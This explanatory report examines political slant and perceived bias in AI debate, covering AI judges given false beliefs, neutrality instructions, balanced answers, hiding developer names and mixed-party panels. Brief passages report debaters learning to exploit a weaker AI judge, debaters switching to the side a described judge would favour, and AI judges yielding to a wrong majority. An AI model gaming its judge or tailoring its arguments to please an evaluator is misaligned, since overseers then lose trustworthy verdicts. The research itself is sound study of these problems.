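An AI judge's own opinion may matter more than its reaction to names. Carro and colleagues' 2026 study wrote beliefs into AI judges' instructions. Half the time the belief was false, for example that no one has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judges then read the same kind of debates as the human participants. The table shows how often judges given a false general belief chose the right answer about the specific claim.

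| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

People with a false belief often changed their minds. Gemini did so less often, and the other two models moved further from the truth after reading both sides. This may reflect how the models followed their instructions more than resistance to the arguments. The instructions told the judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and the models may have prioritized the first instruction.

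A researcher who told an AI judge to act as a Republican would face the same difficulty. Rahman and colleagues tried something similar by giving GPT-4o each human judge's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and having it judge the same claims. In consultancies, these details raised its agreement with the person's verdict from 52% to 65%. In debates they made no real difference, with 66% agreement with the details and 68% without them. Guessing would give 50%.

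The imitation judges were also more accurate than the people they imitated, at 78.5% compared with 70.1% when the debaters knew the judge's profile. An AI playing a Republican is therefore a poor stand-in for a real one, and could fail to discount a debater for its perceived politics where real partisans would.

AI judges can lean towards an answer even when nobody assigns them an opinion. In the 2025 study, on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, the researchers told the judge to stay objective. Yet in the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, it picked the same answer in an average of 84.5% of its 24 judgments per question, whichever models were arguing. In the sum above, this judge's lean seems to have been large compared with the weight of the arguments. On a political question, such a judge could favour one side in nearly every debate without discounting either debater for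 its perceived politics.

### Debaters arguing against their own views

The 2025 study is also relevant to whether a left-leaning model argues the left's case better. To find each debater's opinion, the researchers asked it every question five times and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which all the models were consistent. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured.

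If a model argues better for the side that matches its politics, this could partly offset a judge's discount against that side, and the discount may be correcting for a real advantage. But the advantage may come from the judge. Language models often share opinions, so a debater arguing its own view may also have been arguing the model judge's view.

A second test in the same study fits that explanation. The researchers gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against the model's own view, rating them clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that models write more elaborately when defending a position they do not hold, as people sometimes do when lying. The study had no human judges, so it remains unknown whether a person would find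 a left-leaning model's case for a conservative policy more or less convincing than its case for a liberal one.

### Verdicts that train the debaters

A discount could do more lasting damage if developers used the verdicts for training, as originally proposed for AI debate. Because training rewards winning arguments, debaters will learn to avoid sounding left-wing if judges regularly mark down arguments that do, and they may also stop making some good arguments.

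Models already adapt to their audience without such training. When the 2025 researchers let debaters choose a side after reading a description of the judge, the models often dropped their own opinion and took the side the judge was likely to favour. They rarely switched without the description. Carro and colleagues' 2026 paper describes earlier work in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

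Using several judges would help only if they did not share the same discount. The 2026 study combined its human judges into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But groups in which most members had started with the wrong general belief reached only 44.4%, compared with 86.1% for the other groups. A panel made up mostly of one party would probably reproduce that party's view of the debaters. Adding more copies of one AI model would not help either. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three, and when the judges were all the same model, those in the minority tended to give way to the majority, even when they were right.

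## Can neutral answers or hidden identities reduce the discount?

Instructing a model to be neutral makes its answers look less slanted, and hiding the developer's name removes one cue to its politics. Neither would end readers' discounting of arguments in an AI debate because of perceived slant. A debater has to argue for one side, so it can't give a neutral answer, and readers can see a political lean in a text without knowing who wrote it.

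### Telling a model to be neutral

Alongside their survey of perceived slant, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested a prompt instruction asking the models to take a neutral stance. Readers saw significantly less left-leaning slant in the resulting answers, and the Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction worked particularly well among Republicans. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future. Harrison reports that readers rated the neutral answers as higher in quality and were more likely to trust them.

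Instructing the models to be neutral made them hedge more. Their answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". On the death penalty, a Google model acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that the states remain divided.

The neutral answer differs from a one-sided one in both tone and arguments, and the ratings do not show which mattered more to readers. If tone mattered more, a model could look neutral by calling an issue complex while still giving better arguments for one side.

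Developers' standing instructions to their models have been less effective. Fox Business notes that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included an instruction for ChatGPT to take an objective point of view on politics. Readers still rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning in the first survey.

A neutrality instruction also has to work for readers who disagree about what counts as neutral. The Hoover Institution reports that Westwood called political neutrality in technology "a moving target", because perceptions of slant vary with the reader's ideology and the topic.

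The researchers measured how the answers came across but did not test whether they changed anyone's mind. DiGiuseppe and Robison's out-party warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, and neutral wording might not reverse that effect. Someone who believes that a chatbot's developer supports the other party could see a careful tone as an attempt to hide bias.

### Balancing the two sides

Stray and colleagues tested a more specific remedy, in which the model presents both sides' arguments. They consider an answer neutral if people on opposing sides of an issue approve of it equally and as much as possible.

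They chose 20 contested American issues and divided people by their answer to one survey question on each, such as whether abortion should be legal. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and one balanced. Each balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence saying that reasonable people disagree.

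The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and read one AI answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers scored "strongly disagree" as 0, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1.

To find the most neutral answer to a question *x*, they compared the average approval of each answer *y* on the two sides, written *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*). They first dropped any answer that another one beat, meaning that the other scored higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The answers that remain are the *Pareto frontier*, *P*(*x*). The *maximum equal approval* answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

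*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, for *y* in *P*(*x*)

The average scores for six of the eight types of answer can serve as an example, treated as if they were six answers to one question:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
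| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Grok's default answer and the balanced answer have the same small gap between the two sides, but both sides prefer the balanced answer, so it wins. If the researchers had looked only at the gap, they would have counted an answer that everyone disliked equally as neutral.

Grok's small average gap also hides large gaps in opposite directions on individual topics. Its answers appealed more to the liberal side on abortion and universal basic income, and more to the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

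Stray and colleagues compared the types of answer on each of the 20 issues. The balanced answer won on 12, and no other type won on more than three. The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average.

Conservatives' and liberals' approval of the balanced answer was only about 0.06, or 8%, lower than their approval of an answer arguing their own case. Approval of GPT's default answer was 0.14 lower among conservatives but only 0.03 lower among liberals.

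The averages over all issues are reliable because about 3,700 people read each type of answer. The results for single issues are less reliable because only about 190 people, split between two sides, read each type of answer on each issue. If individual ratings typically varied by 0.3, chance could move a gap by almost 0.1 in either direction, so a few of the 12 wins could have gone to another type of answer.

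A score of 0.68 is also slightly below "agree", so people approved of the balanced answers only mildly. Results on some issues were much worse than the average. Balance lowered conservatives' approval by 26% on abortion and liberals' approval by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

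### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of their models' political neutrality. Each company ran its own set of political prompts through its models and had AI models score the answers. According to Free Systems, OpenAI distinguishes five kinds of bias, while Anthropic aims for "even-handedness" and has published its code.

Anthropic describes two ways of making Claude more even-handed. It puts instructions in Claude's system prompt, which it says make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. It also uses character training, which rewards the model for answers that fit chosen traits.

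These test results are the companies' own claims. Hall, who discloses that he advises Meta on unrelated matters, calls the tests serious but gives two reasons not to rely on them. A model may be unable to detect a slant it acquired in training, and the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades itself.

Stray and colleagues add that the companies disclose too little about their methods, don't define terms such as "bias" and "balance" rigorously, and don't check the scores against human ratings. Anthropic's published code partly addresses the lack of disclosure, but not the lack of checks against human ratings.

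Outside tests are less reassuring. In the table above, liberals approved of both companies' default answers more than conservatives did, and the gap was twice as large for GPT as for Claude. The Washington Post's test put the two companies in the same order. These results don't directly refute the companies' claims, because the tests used different questions and model versions.

CITP Blog points out another gap in most audits, which is that they leave out what a chatbot remembers about its user.

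Even an independently confirmed neutrality score would be of limited use to a debate organiser, because models do not give their default answers when they debate.

### Why a debater can't give a balanced answer

Suppose the organiser of the rent control debate tells both debaters to be neutral. Debater A is supposed to argue for rent control, but instead says that the question is complex and that economists have raised serious objections. Debater B says much the same. The judge learns that the issue is difficult, but she doesn't hear the best case for either side. If only A follows the instruction, B wins because A has also presented the objections to rent control.

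Training would also discourage balance, because a debater that volunteered good points for its opponent would tend to lose.

Debate needs arguments that can change the judge's mind. Stray and colleagues argue that it is acceptable for a neutral AI to persuade people, because an AI that never did would have to hide the facts most likely to change their views.

The transcript as a whole can still be balanced. The balanced answers in the study by Stray and colleagues resemble a one-round debate in which one model writes both speeches, and people on the two political sides approved of them almost equally. However, those answers ended with a statement that reasonable people disagree, whereas a debate judge has to pick a winner. She might approve of hearing both cases and still mark down the one that sounds like the opposing party.

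Ratings of the one-sided answers show how large that reaction could be. Participants rated an answer arguing their own side about 0.75 and one arguing the other side just under 0.50, without knowing which model had written either. Part of this difference is ordinary disagreement with the conclusion, so it overstates any discount for perceived politics.

An organiser could ask debaters to argue their assigned sides in less partisan words. That would be fairly easy for rent control but much harder for abortion, because "fetus" and "unborn child" each suggest a side.

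### Hiding the names

Hiding the debaters' names prevents the judge from reacting to the developers' reputations, which appear to affect ratings even after people have used a model. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings after an interaction still depended on how the model had been presented to them, and concludes that such ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model itself.

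But the readers who saw a left-leaning slant in the first survey did not know the models' names either, so hiding the names removes only one cue, and readers can still judge slant from the text.

Blinding can also fail. A debater might name its own developer or its opponent's, so the organiser would have to check each speech before the judge reads it. Some judges may recognise a chatbot they use every day. Others may assume any AI is "woke" and discount both debaters even without knowing which models they are.

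### One model on both sides

If both debaters are the same model, the developer's reputation can't favor one over the other, even if the judge learns which model it is. But any distrust she has of that developer remains, and discounting both debaters equally leaves her closer to her initial opinion, as the calculation in the previous section showed.

Two copies of one model may also share mistakes. If both have learned the same wrong figure for the number of rental flats in a city, neither is likely to challenge it, but a rival company's model might. An organiser who uses one model for both sides to avoid politics may therefore lose some of the checking that debate is supposed to provide.

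### Swapping sides

If the debaters are two different models, the organiser can run the debate a second time with the sides swapped. Suppose 45 of 100 judges vote for rent control when Claude argues for it and Grok argues against it, and 55 of another 100 judges vote for it when the models swap sides.

A general preference for Grok over Claude should have little effect on the 50% average, because it hurts the rent control side in one debate and helps it in the other.

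The 10-point difference may have arisen because Grok argued better, not because judges reacted to the names. Showing new judges the same two transcripts with the names removed would separate the two explanations.

Swapping does not change how judges react to the arguments themselves. A judge who discounts left-sounding language will discount the case for rent control whichever model makes it. Swapping also works only on the average of many judges. The names may still affect each person's verdict, so swapping is more useful for comparing models than for settling one case with one judge.

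### Judges from both parties

A panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats can cancel out discounts that run in opposite directions. Suppose 60% of judges in each party would vote for Debater A without any discounting. Republicans discount A, and their support for A falls to 44%. Democrats discount B, and their support for A rises to 72%. The mixed panel gives A 58%, close to the original 60%, while a panel of only Republicans would choose B.

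Mixing judges from both parties will not help, however, if both parties discount the same debater. For example, Republicans and Democrats could both distrust a Chinese developer, and averaging their votes would preserve the error.

Stray and colleagues give another reason to include both parties. They expect people to object when an answer makes a weak case for their own side or a misleading case for the other side. They cite Martel and colleagues, who concluded that political motives helped crowd-sourced fact-checking more than they hindered it. In a debate, a Republican judge might notice that the debater defending a conservative position had left out the best argument for it.

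An organiser could accept a verdict only if a majority of each party supports it, a rule similar to maximum equal approval. On questions of value, this would often produce no winner, which may be accurate when the parties disagree about what matters, but on factual questions it would let one party block a correct answer.

### The case for telling judges who is arguing

Hiding which company built a debater can deprive the judge of relevant information. Suppose a debater built by OpenAI argues that a law regulating AI companies would eliminate thousands of jobs. The judge can't check that figure during the debate, and OpenAI's interest in the outcome gives her good reason to treat the figure with caution.

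Naming the models also lets the public hold a company responsible when its debater invents a statistic, which gives the company more reason to fix the fault.

Concealment could also backfire. In Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall expects people to become suspicious once they realise that chatbots are quietly adapting their political answers to each user, and would prefer chatbots to offer an open choice of perspectives. A Democrat who boycotts ChatGPT might also feel deceived if she learned that it had written the case she voted for.

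Hall quotes federal guidance that developers should not build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". In a debate, the organiser assigns the model its side and the judge reads the result. By the same principle, the organiser should at least tell the judge that the debaters did not choose their sides.

Some disclosures are less likely to stir party loyalty. For example, DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected warning, which named no party, did not detectably reduce persuasion. A notice that a coin toss decided the debate sides would not name one either.

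The organiser could therefore explain the coin toss before the debate and reveal the names after the verdict. Judges could then change their votes, and the number who did would indicate how much the names mattered. That number might understate the effect, because people may be reluctant to reverse a decision they have just made. Publishing the names with the transcript would keep the developers accountable.

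This arrangement would not work for the debate about regulating AI companies, because the judge needs to know about the conflict of interest before she votes. But the organiser could tell her that the law would apply to the debater's developer without naming the company.

### When neutral answers blur the facts

A model can seem neutral by being vague about things that are not in doubt. Free Systems gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's meme tweets had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that people had to decide for themselves. Google soon fixed the answer.

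American broadcasters faced a similar problem under the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said the rule gave fringe views too much time and led stations to avoid contentious subjects. Hall thinks a model should set out the competing positions when a question turns on values, and state the conclusion plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. He concedes that deciding which questions are settled is very hard.

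Stray and colleagues hope that maximum equal approval will encourage accuracy, because people object to misleading arguments. They have not tested this, and the 20 issues they used were all questions of policy and value. People can object to a misleading claim only if they recognise it as misleading, and the economic misconceptions in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were very common. A balanced answer on whether tax cuts pay for themselves would give equal space to a claim that most academic economists reject. People on both sides might approve of that answer, and those who believed the claim would have little reason to change their minds.
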